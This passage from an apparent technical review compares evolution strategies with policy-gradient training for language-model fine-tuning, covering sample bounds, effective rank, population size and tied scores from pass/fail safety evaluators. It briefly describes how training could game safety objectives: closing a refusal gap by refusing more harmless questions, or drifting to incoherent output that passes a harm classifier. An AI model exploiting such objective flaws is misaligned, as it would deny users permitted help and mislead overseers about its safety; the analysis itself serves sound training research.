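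Vemula and colleagues derived upper bounds on the number of samples each approach needs to reach a point where the squared length of the gradient is at most ε (here a tolerance, not the noise). For noise in the weights, the bound is of order d²/ε³, where d is the number of weights. For noise in the actions, it is of order p²H⁴/ε⁴, where p is the number of dimensions of an action and H is the number of steps. The second bound does not depend on d because the method computes exactly how each weight affects the action. When evaluations are nearly noiseless, the bound for weight noise improves to d²/ε², so a method that adds noise to the weights would need more samples with noisy raters than with a deterministic rule.

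Their experiments followed the same pattern. In one, a network with 21,840 weights had to classify handwritten digits, and its only feedback was whether each guess was right. Adding noise to the actions worked better than adding it to the weights. In two simulated locomotion tasks, the controllers were linear, with 16 weights in one task and 102 in the other. Action noise worked better over short runs, but weight noise overtook it as the runs got longer, up to the 200 steps tested.

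A language model has far more weights than these networks and also takes many steps. For a billion weights, d² is 10¹⁸, and for a response of 1,000 tokens, H⁴ is 10¹². If we ignore everything else in the bounds, d² and H⁴ are equal at about 32,000 tokens, a length that a long agent run can exceed. This comparison is only a rough guide because both bounds are upper limits and the analysis covers continuous actions, such as the force applied at a joint, rather than a choice among tokens.

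The bounds are also pessimistic if only a few directions in weight space matter. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a linear model whose inputs are all duplicated. This doubles the number of weights without making the problem harder, and ES behaves just as before if the trainer scales down the noise and the step size. The strongest evidence against the pessimistic view is that Qiu and colleagues got better results on their puzzle with ES, using a population of only 30, than with GRPO. They attribute this partly to drawing the noise once per response rather than at every token, but acknowledge that there is still no direct evidence for their account of why the two methods behave differently. Their results show that the d² bound is a poor guide to what ES needs in practice, but not that policy gradients fail on non-differentiable scores, since the GRPO models in the same experiments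 were trained on the same kind of score.

A trainer can also combine weight perturbations with policy gradients. In ESRL, the method of *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026), each perturbed copy of a model generates one response, and the perturbations make the responses more varied. The model is then updated by backpropagation, using an ordinary log-likelihood gradient weighted by the responses' relative rewards.

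### When a backward pass is the obstacle

Some good reasons to use zeroth-order methods concern the model rather than the evaluator. Some hardware and software can run a model but not differentiate it. A model may also contain a step that has no derivative, such as a hard choice of which inputs to read. In these cases ∇log π is unavailable, so the policy gradient can't be computed.

Integer weights can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, so training them with backpropagation requires some approximation. Sarkar and colleagues instead used ES, with populations of up to 1,048,576, to train a small language model with 8-bit integer weights from scratch on ordinary text prediction. The model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a floating-point transformer trained by backpropagation. The two models had different architectures, so the result doesn't cleanly compare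 the training methods, but it does show that ES can train a language model with integer weights. When fine-tuning a quantised model, whose weights have been rounded to save memory, the trainer can instead freeze the rounded weights and backpropagate into a low-rank adapter.

The most common reason to use zeroth-order methods is to save memory. Adapters reduce the memory needed for the gradient and the optimiser's running averages, but Tan and colleagues point out that training them still takes most of the memory used to store intermediate results. On a model with 8 billion weights, their zeroth-order method peaked at 17.82 gigabytes, 0.5% more than running the model takes. However, the training loss was differentiable, so the result supports using zeroth-order methods to save memory, but not to handle non-differentiable rewards.

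### Objectives that belong to the whole model

The derivation above assumed that each response has its own score and that the objective is the average of these scores. Some safety goals do not have this form. For example, a trainer might want to reduce the violation rate in whichever category of harm is worst. A response then has no score of its own, because how much a violation matters depends on the rates in the other categories. ES handles this directly by using each perturbed model's worst category rate as its score.

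A policy gradient can handle it too, with a little more work. Let a_j be the violation rate in category j. Each a_j is an average over responses, so it has a policy gradient of its own. The maximum of the rates has a smooth approximation:

S = (1/k) log Σ exp(k a_j)

The gradient of S is Σ w_j ∇a_j, with weights w_j = exp(k a_j) / Σ exp(k a_i). Suppose three categories have violation rates of 2%, 5% and 9%, and k is 50. S is then 9.3%, close to the true maximum, and the weights are 0.026, 0.116 and 0.858. The trainer gives each violation a penalty proportional to its category's weight, averages within each category, and recomputes the weights as the rates change. The worst category gets most of the weight, which shifts to the other categories as it improves.

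Sampling noise makes the worst category harder to identify for both methods. With 100 prompts per category, a true rate of 5% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so a category may look worst only by chance. A larger k approximates the maximum more closely but makes the weights more sensitive to these errors. Measuring one model's rates across 13 categories takes 1,300 responses, which a policy gradient can also use for its update. Measuring the worst rate of every model in an ES population of 30 at the same precision takes 39,000.

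The same approach works for any smooth function of averages, including a gap between groups. Suppose a model refuses a = 30% of harmless questions from one group of users and b = 10% from another, and the trainer wants to minimise the squared gap (a − b)². Its gradient is 2(a − b)(∇a − ∇b), or 0.4(∇a − ∇b), so the trainer penalises refusals to the first group by 0.4 and rewards refusals to the second by the same amount. The objective is flawed because the model can close the gap by refusing more harmless questions from the second group. Training with ES would create the same incentive, although it would be harder to see in a single number. Adding a penalty on the overall refusal rate would counter it.

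Calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, is a more contested example. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, ask a model a factual question and then, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the answer. They measure self-knowledge as

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model says yes when its factual answer is right, and the false alarm rate is how often it says yes when its answer is wrong. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. A model that says yes equally often in both cases scores 0. The score is computed over the whole set of questions. Park and colleagues write that they chose ES because backpropagation "cannot compute gradients across independent inference passes".

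But the reward they train on can be split so that each pair of questions has its own reward. Let C be 1 if the factual answer is right and A be 1 if the model's claim about its knowledge matches the result, with each 0 otherwise. The pair's reward is C + A. The log-probability of the two responses is the sum of their separate log-probabilities, so a trainer can backpropagate through each conversation on its own and multiply both gradients by the shared reward. Park and colleagues include reinforcement learning among the baselines they compare with ES.

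Training raised d′ from 0.29 to 1.02 for a model with 3 billion weights. The reported figures imply that before training, the model claimed to know the answer to 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. Afterwards, these rates were 71% and 31%. The improvement carried over to a prompt, not used in training, that offered "I don't know" as an answer. So a reward computed separately for each question pair was enough to improve d′, which can't be split up that way, and a policy gradient could have used the same reward. A policy gradient could even target d′ directly, because d′ is a smooth function of averages as long as neither rate is 0 or 1.

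*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a related ability, the way models express uncertainty, and cites several earlier studies that used a model's internal confidence as a reward. This work counts against a claim by Qiu and colleagues that reinforcement learning cannot fine-tune a model on signals such as its own confidence. However, if the score depends on the weights directly as well as through the text, the full gradient has a second term, E[∇r], which the policy gradient omits and ES includes automatically.

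Among these objectives, the case for ES is strongest when the objective is a single grade with no known structure. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 conversations of 300 tokens each and returns one grade for the whole model. A policy gradient is still valid if the trainer treats the conversations as one long response, but then the trainer has only one grade for 300,000 tokens. The noise in an ES estimate would not grow with the length of that response. However, the auditor would have to grade every perturbed model, so ES is practical here only if the auditor is a program.

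### Learning from human comparisons

Human raters often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to score each one. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) turns such comparisons into a zeroth-order update. The method perturbs the weights by a small distance μ in a random direction v. The original and perturbed models each produce a response, and a panel of raters votes on which is better. The share of votes for the perturbed model's response indicates how much better that response is.

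That step needs a model of how people choose, commonly the Bradley–Terry model. In it, the probability of preferring one response over another depends on the difference between their rewards, so the log-odds of the vote estimate that difference. If 60% of raters prefer the perturbed model's response, the estimated difference is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A unanimous vote would imply an infinite difference, so the method caps the vote share. It then averages the estimated differences over many pairs of responses and multiplies the average by d/μ, where d is the number of weights. It moves the weights along v by an amount proportional to the result.

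The log-odds of a small panel's vote are a biased estimate, and dividing by μ magnifies the error, so μ cannot be too small. Zhang and Ying prove that the method reaches a point where the gradient is small, using on the order of d⁸H³/ε⁵ human judgements, up to a logarithmic factor. For a billion weights, d⁸ is 10⁷². The method may need far fewer judgements in practice, but the proof does not show that it is usable at that size.

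Zhang and Ying's experiment was much smaller. An agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid for 20 steps, and 40% of its moves went in the opposite direction to the one it chose. The agent had 100 parameters, and each update used 1,000 pairs of runs with 1,000 simulated raters per pair, or a million judgements. Its average return was 1.94 ± 0.09, a modest improvement on the 1.80 ± 0.09 from the usual approach of fitting a reward model. With a different model of how people choose and only 100 raters per pair, the gap was wider, at 2.02 against 1.63. Zhang and Ying list the number of human queries as a limitation and suggest replacing human raters with AI.

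Comparisons do not require perturbed weights either. A trainer can sample two responses from the same model, ask which is better, and give the winner a higher reward in an ordinary policy gradient. More commonly, the trainer fits a reward model, a neural network that learns from comparisons to score any response. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Zhang and Ying object that DPO's derivation fails when the environment responds unpredictably, and DPO did very badly in their grid, with a return of −4.13. The objection does not apply to plain text generation, where the next state is always the text so far plus the chosen token, but it could matter for agents that use tools.

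A reward model can stand in for human raters or any other evaluator that is slow, expensive or closed. Its differentiability rarely helps, because sampling still blocks the gradient from reaching the language model's weights. Trainers therefore usually treat the reward model as another source of scores and apply a policy gradient. It can score every response with little compute, and its scores have gradations that a yes/no verdict lacks. However, training can move the language model towards responses unlike those the reward model learned from, where its predictions may be wrong. Fresh labels from the original evaluator can correct this, but only if the trainer keeps collecting them as the language model changes.

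## Variance in a space of billions of weights

With 30 random directions and 7 billion weights, a zeroth-order estimate is almost at right angles to the gradient it estimates, so classical theory predicts that large models will train extremely slowly this way. Language models have nevertheless improved under such updates. The explanation depends on how sharply the score curves in the directions the noise pushes the model.

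### The length and direction of an estimate

The estimator's most favourable case is one where the evaluator makes no errors and the score is linear near the current weights, with gradient g. If the random direction u is standard normal noise in d dimensions, the estimate from that one direction is (u·g)u, which averages to g. Its squared length, (u·g)²‖u‖², averages (d + 2)‖g‖², since ‖u‖² is about d and (u·g)² averages ‖g‖².

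Now average N independent estimates. The squared length of the result is a sum of N² products divided by N². In N of these products an estimate multiplies itself, which gives (d + 2)‖g‖² on average. The other N(N − 1) involve two independent estimates and average ‖g‖². The expected squared length is therefore

[N(d + 2) + N(N − 1)] / N² × ‖g‖² = (1 + (d + 1)/N) ‖g‖²

Here N is the number of directions, so mirrored pairs would require scoring 2N models. Malladi and colleagues give a nearly identical factor, (d + N − 1)/N, for noise vectors that all have length √d. In the earlier two-weight example, d = 2 and N = 1, so their factor is 2. The gradient (3, 1) has squared length 10, and the estimates (4, 4) and (2, −2) have squared lengths 32 and 8, which average 20, twice the gradient's.

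The component of the estimate along the gradient averages ‖g‖, while its total length is about ‖g‖√(d/N) when d is much larger than N. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient is therefore about √(N/d). For d = 7 billion weights and N = 30 directions, the cosine is 0.000065, an angle of 89.996 degrees. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a ratio of about 15,000 units of sideways movement for every unit in the useful direction. Raising the cosine to 0.5 would take over two billion directions per update.

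*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that random directions in a space of billions of weights are nearly orthogonal, and that no practical population size changes this. It concludes that direct ES is "ineffective and unstable" for large language models, and instead searches only a small space built from known descent directions.

The geometry is correct, but sideways movement does harm only where the score curves. The classical prediction assumes that the score might curve as sharply in every direction as it does in the sharpest one. With d weights and N directions per update, the trainer would have to divide the step size by (d + N − 1)/N to be sure of progress, and training would slow by the same factor. A model with 13 billion weights and one direction per update would need 13 billion times as many steps. At that size, Malladi and colleagues used 32 times as many steps as backpropagation and matched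 or came within 1% of its results on 7 of 11 tasks. The comparison is loose because the backpropagation runs used a different optimiser (Adam), but that can't account for the gap between 32 and 13 billion.

### What one step gains

Dailey and colleagues work out the expected gain from one ES update. Near the current weights, approximate the score by a slope and a downward curve:

f(θ + Δ) ≈ f(θ) + g·Δ − ½ ΔᵀHΔ

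H is the negated Hessian of the score, so a positive diagonal entry means that the score curves downward along the corresponding weight. The update is Δ = (α/N) Σ z_n ε_n, with z-scores z_n and noise vectors ε_n as before.

Suppose first that the slope accounts for nearly all the differences between the scores. The z-score z_n is then the component of ε_n along the gradient and, as shown earlier, the average update moves the weights about α in that direction. This raises the score by about α‖g‖, whatever the population size.

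At right angles to the gradient, z_n is independent of the noise it multiplies, so the update is an average of N unrelated random vectors. Each coordinate has variance α²/N. Noise of variance σ² lowers a curved score by σ²/2 times the trace of H on average, as the earlier Taylor expansion showed. Replacing σ² with α²/N gives the cost of the sideways movement, and the expected gain is

α‖g‖ − α² tr(H) / (2N)

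This leaves out smaller terms, such as the risk of overshooting along the gradient. Total curvature limits training, and the number of weights does not appear in the expression. If a model gained a billion weights with no effect on its score, the update would be longer and less aligned with the gradient, but the expected gain would stay the same.

In an invented example, the gradient has length 5 and the trace is 200,000, the figure used earlier for a model with a billion weights. The step size is 0.0005, as in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues.

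| Population size N | Gain from the slope | Cost of curvature | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | −0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.0025 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 | 0.0023 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.00003 | 0.0025 |

A population of 5 makes the model worse, while a population of 30 improves it. Going from 30 to 1,000 increases the improvement by only about half and takes 33 times as many evaluations. But a larger population also allows a larger step. The best step size is N‖g‖/tr(H), which gives a gain of N‖g‖²/(2 tr(H)). This gain grows in proportion to N until overshooting becomes a problem. A small population therefore improves the model less per update, and the gains in the table level off partly because the step size is fixed.

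As the model approaches an optimum, the gain from the slope shrinks, but the amount that curvature subtracts from it does not. In the example, with N = 30, progress stops when the gradient's length has dropped from 5 to 1.7. The trainer then needs a smaller step or a larger population.

### Effective rank

Only curvature along the gradient limits the step size in exact gradient ascent. If the sharpest curvature in any direction is ℓ, a well-chosen step gains at least ‖g‖²/(2ℓ). Dividing this by the best ES gain gives tr(H)/(ℓN). The ratio tr(H)/ℓ is the effective rank, r. It equals d if all directions are equally curved, and k if k directions are equally curved and the rest are flat. ES is then slower than exact gradient ascent by a factor of about r/N instead of d/N.

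Malladi and colleagues prove a version of this for their two-point method, stated for a loss to be minimised. Their central assumption is that a single matrix with effective rank at most r bounds the Hessian from above throughout a neighbourhood of the current weights. The radius of that neighbourhood is the step size times d times the largest gradient of any training example. Under this assumption, the decrease in loss from a zeroth-order step can equal that from a gradient step divided by a factor proportional to r/N. Over a whole training run, the number of steps grows by a factor of order r/N + 1, provided two further conditions hold. The squared gradient must be at least proportional to the remaining excess loss, which rules out flat regions far from the optimum, and the noise from sampling training examples must shrink as the loss approaches its minimum.

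A low effective rank is a hard condition to meet because small curvatures add up. Suppose 20 directions have curvature 1 and a billion others have curvature 0.00000001. The trace and the effective rank are then both 30. If the billion directions have curvature 0.000001, the effective rank rises to 1,020, even though each of them is a million times flatter than the sharp ones.

Malladi and colleagues did not measure the effective rank of their models, which would have taken too much computation. They relied on studies of other neural networks, where most of the Hessian's eigenvalues (its curvatures along perpendicular directions) lie near zero and a few are large. They also assumed that earlier training had already made the model fairly good at the task. A suitable prompt helps by making the task resemble the text prediction the model was first trained on, and in their preliminary experiments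 the method worked only with such prompts. Their theory gets indirect support from the finding that full training, low-rank adapters and trainable prefixes converged at similar rates. If the number of trained parameters, d, controlled the speed, adapters and prefixes should have converged much faster, because they train far fewer parameters.

The idea that fine-tuning has a small effective dimension is older. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that common pretrained models have a low-dimensional parameterisation that works as well for fine-tuning as the full set of weights. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites a more extreme case, in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through updates to only 13 parameters. These results show that a small space contains a good solution.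 For ES to work on all the weights, random movement through the rest of the space must also do little damage.

### Random perturbations of trained models

In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how models of different sizes respond to random noise. They used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and three tasks: school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions and sentence completion. For each model, task and σ, they made batches of 240 perturbed models and scored each on the same 320 prompts. They then estimated the expected improvement from the best of N perturbed models.

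On all three tasks, this improvement levelled off at an N of about 30 to 40, and larger models did not need a larger N. Liang and colleagues take this as evidence against the classical objection. They suggest that a few sharply curved directions control improvement and that the number of these directions does not grow with model size, so many different perturbations share useful components.

But the test can't distinguish this from less favourable explanations. If the score is linear in the weights, half of all small perturbations improve the model, regardless of the number of dimensions. The best of N improves it on average by σ‖g‖ times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, which is 1.16 for N = 5, 2.04 for N = 30 and 2.25 for N = 50. The curve therefore flattens at the same N whether the model has a hundred weights or a hundred billion. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that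 maxima generally show diminishing returns. The classical objection is about how efficiently an update follows the gradient, and it is consistent with many perturbations each helping a little.

Their results at larger σ are more informative because the average drop in accuracy reflects total curvature. The table gives their GSM8K results, with the last column calculated from their reported averages and baseline accuracies.

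| Weights | Perturbed models that improved, σ = 0.0003 | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.003 | Average fall in accuracy, σ = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.3% | 0% | 0% | 58 points |
| 1.5 billion | 63.3% | 44.2% | 0% | 13 points |
| 3 billion | 48.8% | 29.2% | 0% | 18 points |
| 7 billion | 43.3% | 10.8% | 0% | 6 points |

If total curvature grew in proportion to the number of weights, noise of the same σ should damage the largest model far more than the smallest, but it damaged the largest less. A fall of 58 points is too large for the quadratic approximation to hold, and accuracy cannot fall below zero. Still, the damage did not grow with model size, which is good evidence that the damage from sideways movement doesn't scale with d. In a separate estimate on the same task, Liang and colleagues found that the effective rank of the smoothed score fell as models grew.

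The results for small perturbations are harder to interpret. At σ = 0.0001, 86.7% of perturbations improved the 1.5-billion-weight model and 3.3% improved the 0.5-billion-weight model. If the score were smooth, about half would improve each model. Measured accuracy probably fluctuates over very short distances, so the unperturbed model can sit at a small local peak or dip.

Liang and colleagues also found that continuing to train with fixed settings can lower a model's score. When they trained the model with 1.5 billion weights on 100 mathematics problems, its score on those problems rose and then fell, with both ES and GRPO. They attribute this to steep directions being quickly exhausted while random movement keeps accumulating along flatter ones, which still have some curvature. On a number puzzle, larger ES populations delayed the decline and made it smaller. Stopping early, or reducing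 the noise during training, should also help.

### Improving when every perturbed model is worse

Dailey and colleagues showed that ES can keep improving a model even when none of the perturbed models are good, which suggests that it doesn't work by finding good ones and moving towards them. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 4 × 4 Sudoku and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Each run had 500 updates, with N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005. Every perturbed model answered all 800 training problems, always choosing its most probable token. The researchers also scored the unperturbed model, which they call the parent.

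At the start of training, a sizeable share of the perturbed models beat the parent. Partway through, that share fell to zero and stayed at or near zero, while the parent kept improving. The same happened with OLMo 2 7B, another language model, and with a 60,000-weight network that classified handwritten digits. The effect was weaker when the models were scored on fewer problems, because a noisier score lets some perturbed models beat the parent by luck.

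The invented example from earlier shows how this is possible. With a trace of 200,000 and σ = 0.001, the average perturbed model scores 0.1 below its parent. The slope spreads the scores by only about 0.005, so in practice all 30 are worse. Z-scoring removes the shared drop of 0.1 and keeps the differences, which still indicate the uphill direction. The update then averages out much of the noise and moves each weight by about α/√N, or 0.00009, compared with 0.001 for a single perturbation. The drop caused by curvature depends on the square of this distance, so it is 120 times smaller for the update than for a single perturbation, and the parent gains 0.0017 overall.

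The shared loss is nearly the same for every perturbed model partly because high-dimensional noise vectors have almost equal lengths. For 7 billion weights and σ = 0.001, their lengths average about 84, with a standard deviation of 0.0007.

Dailey and colleagues applied 300 random perturbations at each of nine noise scales to copies of the model saved at different points in training. Around the original model, larger noise spread the scores out but barely changed their average. After 100 updates, larger noise clearly lowered the average, and after 500, the Sudoku scores at σ = 0.001 were several standard deviations below the parent model's score. So the low total curvature that makes a small population sufficient is partly a property of the starting point, and training can increase the curvature.

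The obvious alternative is a smaller σ, at which some perturbed models still beat the parent. Dailey and colleagues trained on Sudoku with σ = 0.0001 and 0.00025, and the model improved much less than with 0.001. When they moved the model along a random direction, its accuracy fluctuated over distances much shorter than the usual perturbation, and they treat this jaggedness as noise with standard deviation s. The average movement along the gradient is then α multiplied by

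ρ = ‖g‖ / √(‖g‖² + σ² tr(H²)/2 + s²/σ²)

The last term dominates when σ is small, so noise hides the slope, and the middle term dominates when σ is large, because perturbed models then differ mainly in the curvature along their perturbation directions. The best σ is (2s²/tr(H²))^(1/4), which grows with the square root of s, so it only doubles when the noise quadruples. Directions that did well at a large σ also tended to do well at a small one, as they should if this account is correct.

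Dailey and colleagues also replaced the weighted average with the best of the 30 perturbations, shrunk to the length of a normal update. The model still improved, even though every candidate was worse than the parent, but less than with the full update. In theory, the single perturbation makes 37% of the full update's progress along the gradient, so most of the useful information is in the other 29 scores. This is because the best of 30 normal draws is about 2.04 standard deviations above average, and shrinking the perturbation divides its effect by √30.

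This weakens the explanation that Liang and colleagues gave for small populations, although Qiu is a co-author of both papers. Perturbed models that improve on the parent may be common early in training, but ES doesn't depend on them. Both accounts require total curvature to be modest, but they may differ on how few directions carry it. In the quadratic model, if the average perturbed model is three standard deviations below its parent, then tr(H)²/tr(H²), another measure of effective rank, must be at least 18, so the curvature can't come from just two or three directions.

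The average score of the population can be far below that of the model being trained, so a trainer who wants to know whether that model is getting safer has to score it separately. This adds one evaluation to each update.

### Population size and model size

Dailey and colleagues tested the predicted plateau. From saved copies of the Sudoku model, they computed 30 independent updates at each of several population sizes and measured how much each update helped. The average improvement rose with N and levelled off at about N = 30, while the length of the update kept shrinking in proportion to 1/√N. This matches the formula for the expected gain. The sideways movement was still thousands of times larger than the useful movement, but it no longer reduced the improvement much.

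Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared population sizes across models. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and recorded a running average of the reward. After 300 updates it stood as follows:

| Weights | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.442 | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.529 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.845 | 0.844 |
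| 3 billion | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.903 |

The smallest model needed a population of N = 32 to come within 0.01 of the result for N = 64, while the two larger models needed only N = 16. With N = 8, the smallest model got worse during training, falling from 0.478 after 100 updates to 0.442 after 300. Ba and colleagues conclude that larger models need smaller populations.

Part of this pattern arises because the larger models already scored close to the maximum of 1, so their results had less room to differ. The shortfall with N = 16 was 7.5% of the gap between the N = 64 result and the maximum for the smallest model, 3.3% for the middle one and 3.1% for the largest. By this measure, there is still an improvement from 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, but little sign of a further improvement at 3 billion. The results still contradict the classical prediction that the population would have to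 grow sixfold between the smallest and largest model to keep the same accuracy.

Mirrored pairs did not help in their experiments, either in training or on new problems. Pairing works by cancelling noise that both members share. It reduced the variance on a sentiment classification task, where both members process the same fixed text. On GSM8K, each model writes its own solution, so once an early token differs, the texts diverge and their scores share less noise. Most safety evaluations also score newly written text, so pairing may be of limited use there too.

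The right population size also depends on the score. Malladi and colleagues could use a single pair because their usual loss changes continuously. Qiu and colleagues used 30 perturbed models, with rewards based largely on right and wrong answers. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that the coarseness of the reward sets the minimum population, since tied scores carry no information, and that z-scoring makes small populations worse. With N = 2, the z-scores are always +1 and −1, whether the scores differ by 0.5 or 0.001, so an uninformative comparison moves the model as far as an informative one.

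### When the average update approaches the gradient

The theorem of Sarkar and colleagues concerns the average update rather than the scatter around it. The average update approaches the true gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, written σ = o(d^(−1/2)). The error is then of order (σ√d)^a, where a is between 0 and 1 and measures how smoothly the gradient varies. If the gradient changes at most in proportion to distance, a is 1.

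Under this condition, jumps in the score outside the smooth region around the current weights do no harm as long as the score grows no faster than a polynomial, because the noise almost never reaches that far. The theorem also assumes that the lengths of the weight vector and the gradient stay bounded as the model grows.

A σ of 0.001 is well above 1/√d for models with billions of weights. Dailey and colleagues found fluctuations at distances much shorter than a perturbation, which suggests that the smooth region is tiny, if it exists at all, when a model always picks its most probable token. Random sampling makes the expected score smooth, but each measured score then includes sampling noise. The theorem also doesn't cover how many perturbations it takes to estimate the average. It therefore explains why ES can behave like gradient ascent in very wide networks with very small noise, but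 not why a population of 30 succeeded with σ = 0.001.

### Where safety objectives may differ

The language-model experiments with small populations used puzzles, mathematics and other questions with checkable answers. A safety score may have a weaker gradient, a noisier evaluator and different curvature, and the formula for the expected gain depends on all three.

Noise in the score can make updates worsen the model on average. In the invented example, 30 perturbed models gave an expected gain of 0.0017 per update. If random evaluator error adds a standard deviation of 0.02 to each model's average score, compared with the spread of 0.005 that comes from the slope, the factor ρ falls to 0.24 and the gain from the slope drops from 0.0025 to 0.0006. Curvature still subtracts 0.0008, because z-scoring keeps the length of the update the same, so the model gets slightly worse on average. Avoiding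 this decline would take more than 41 perturbed models. Scoring more responses per model would also help by reducing the noise, but neither change would remove systematic errors, which affect the update as if they were part of the slope.

A pass/fail safety score may also need a σ large enough to damage the model. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, σ = 0.003 made every perturbed model worse at mathematics, and σ = 0.01 reduced the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy from 94% to almost zero. A model that can no longer write coherent answers may well pass a harm classifier, so at a large σ the score could favour directions that damage the model.

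The effective-rank argument is most convincing when the model is already fairly good at the task. That may be true of a chat model that has had safety training and needs a small correction. It is less clear for a base model that has never learned to refuse, or for a new kind of violation. The theorem of Malladi and colleagues also requires a smooth loss with a Hessian, and a pass/fail score is not smooth. The natural substitute is the Hessian of the smoothed score, but nobody appears to have measured its effective rank for a safety evaluator.

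Training on narrow data may make the curvature worse. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* describes experiments in which a 70-million-weight language model learned a narrow task and then resumed training on general text. The more concentrated the task data was, the more curvature contributed to the model forgetting the task. The experiments used ordinary gradients and a very small model. If the finding holds more widely, training on a narrow set of harmful prompts could lead ES into regions where sideways movement harms performance, as happened with Sudoku.

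The trace in the formula applies only to the score that the trainer measures. A direction can be flat for a harm classifier and steep for arithmetic, or the reverse, so an update that leaves the safety score unchanged could still damage other abilities. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) analyses the reverse case, in which training on another task damages safety. It proves that a random update should reduce safety only in proportion to the average curvature, and that it is very unlikely to overlap much with the few directions on which safety depends. Real fine-tuning generally does more damage than this predicts because its updates are not random. An ES update has a nearly random part and a systematic part. The nearly random part is perpendicular to the gradient and should do little harm in a single step, although the movement accumulates over hundreds of steps. The systematic part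 lies along the gradient and is thousands of times shorter, but averaging over more perturbations would not reduce the harm it does.

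## Yes/no scores and rare violations

With a pass/fail evaluator, two perturbed models often get the same score. If each gives one unsafe response in a batch of 64 prompts, the difference between their scores is zero, so the comparison adds nothing to the update. Ties become more common as the model gets safer, because nearly every response passes.

### How often two models tie

Cho and Han, in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, estimate the probability q that the two members of a mirrored pair tie:

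q ≈ 1 / √(4πB · p(1 − p)(1 − ρ))

B is the number of prompts in the batch, and p is the share of prompts that the models pass. The formula is the same if p is the violation rate instead. ρ is the correlation between the two models' verdicts on the same prompt. It is 1 if they always pass and fail together and 0 if their verdicts are unrelated.

The formula comes from assigning each prompt a value of +1 if only the first model passes, −1 if only the second passes, and 0 if the verdicts agree. This value has mean zero and variance 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). The models tie when the values sum to zero over the batch of B prompts. The sum has B times the variance of a single value and, for a large batch, follows a bell curve, so the probability of a tie is about 1/√(2π × the sum's variance).

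Cho and Han checked the formula on GSM8K, using 200 random pairs at σ = 0.001 for each combination of three Qwen2.5 models and four batch sizes from 4 to 32 problems. The mean absolute error over the 12 combinations was 0.020. For the model with 1.5 billion weights and 16 problems, the formula predicted that 18.6% of pairs would tie, and 19% did.

If each pair ties independently with probability q, all n pairs tie with probability qⁿ. The smallest n that gives at least a 95% chance of a difference is log 0.05 / log q, rounded up. Cho and Han call this the availability threshold, and in their 12 combinations it was between 2 and 5 pairs, or at most ten scored models. A population of this size will usually produce a difference in score, but that difference may not point in a useful direction.

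### When violations are rare

The models in that check solved between 31% and 64% of the problems, and ties are relatively uncommon in that range. But a chat model that has already had safety training might violate a rule on only 2% or 0.1% of test prompts. The table compares the formula's results with a direct calculation from the same assumptions, using invented cases with 64 prompts and ρ = 0.8.

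| Violation rate | q from the formula | q counted directly | Pairs for a 95% chance of a difference | Responses to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2 | 256 |
| 2% | 0.56 | 0.64 | 7 | 896 |
| 0.1% | 2.49 | 0.97 | 118 | 15,104 |

At a 2% violation rate, the formula alone would suggest six pairs. A direct count starts from the probability that the two models get different scores on a given prompt, which is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.2, or 0.8%. In 60% of cases, they get the same score on every prompt in the batch, and in another 4% the differences cancel.

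At a violation rate of 0.1%, the formula gives a probability above 1, because the sum is nearly always zero and its distribution no longer resembles a bell curve. A single model completes all 64 prompts without a violation 94% of the time (0.999⁶⁴), so most batches provide no training signal.

When violations are this rare, the trainer needs roughly 3/(p(1 − ρ)) responses in total for a 95% chance of seeing any difference in scores, where p is the violation rate. This total is about the same whether the trainer adds prompts or pairs. A larger σ would lower ρ and so reduce ties, but it would also degrade the perturbed models more.

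These counts are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that all prompts are equally risky. Suppose the model fails 20% of the time on one prompt in 200 and never on the others. The average violation rate is still 0.1%, but 73% of batches contain no risky prompt, and in those batches every pair ties, no matter how many pairs the trainer adds. Cho and Han therefore recommend directly measuring the tie rate before training. Their test uses 200 pairs and 16 prompts, which requires 6,400 responses.

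### Normalising the scores of a few pairs

Ties do not fully explain why very small populations fail. In the example with 16 problems, two pairs both tie only 3.6% of the time, yet training with two pairs and z-scored differences broke the model.

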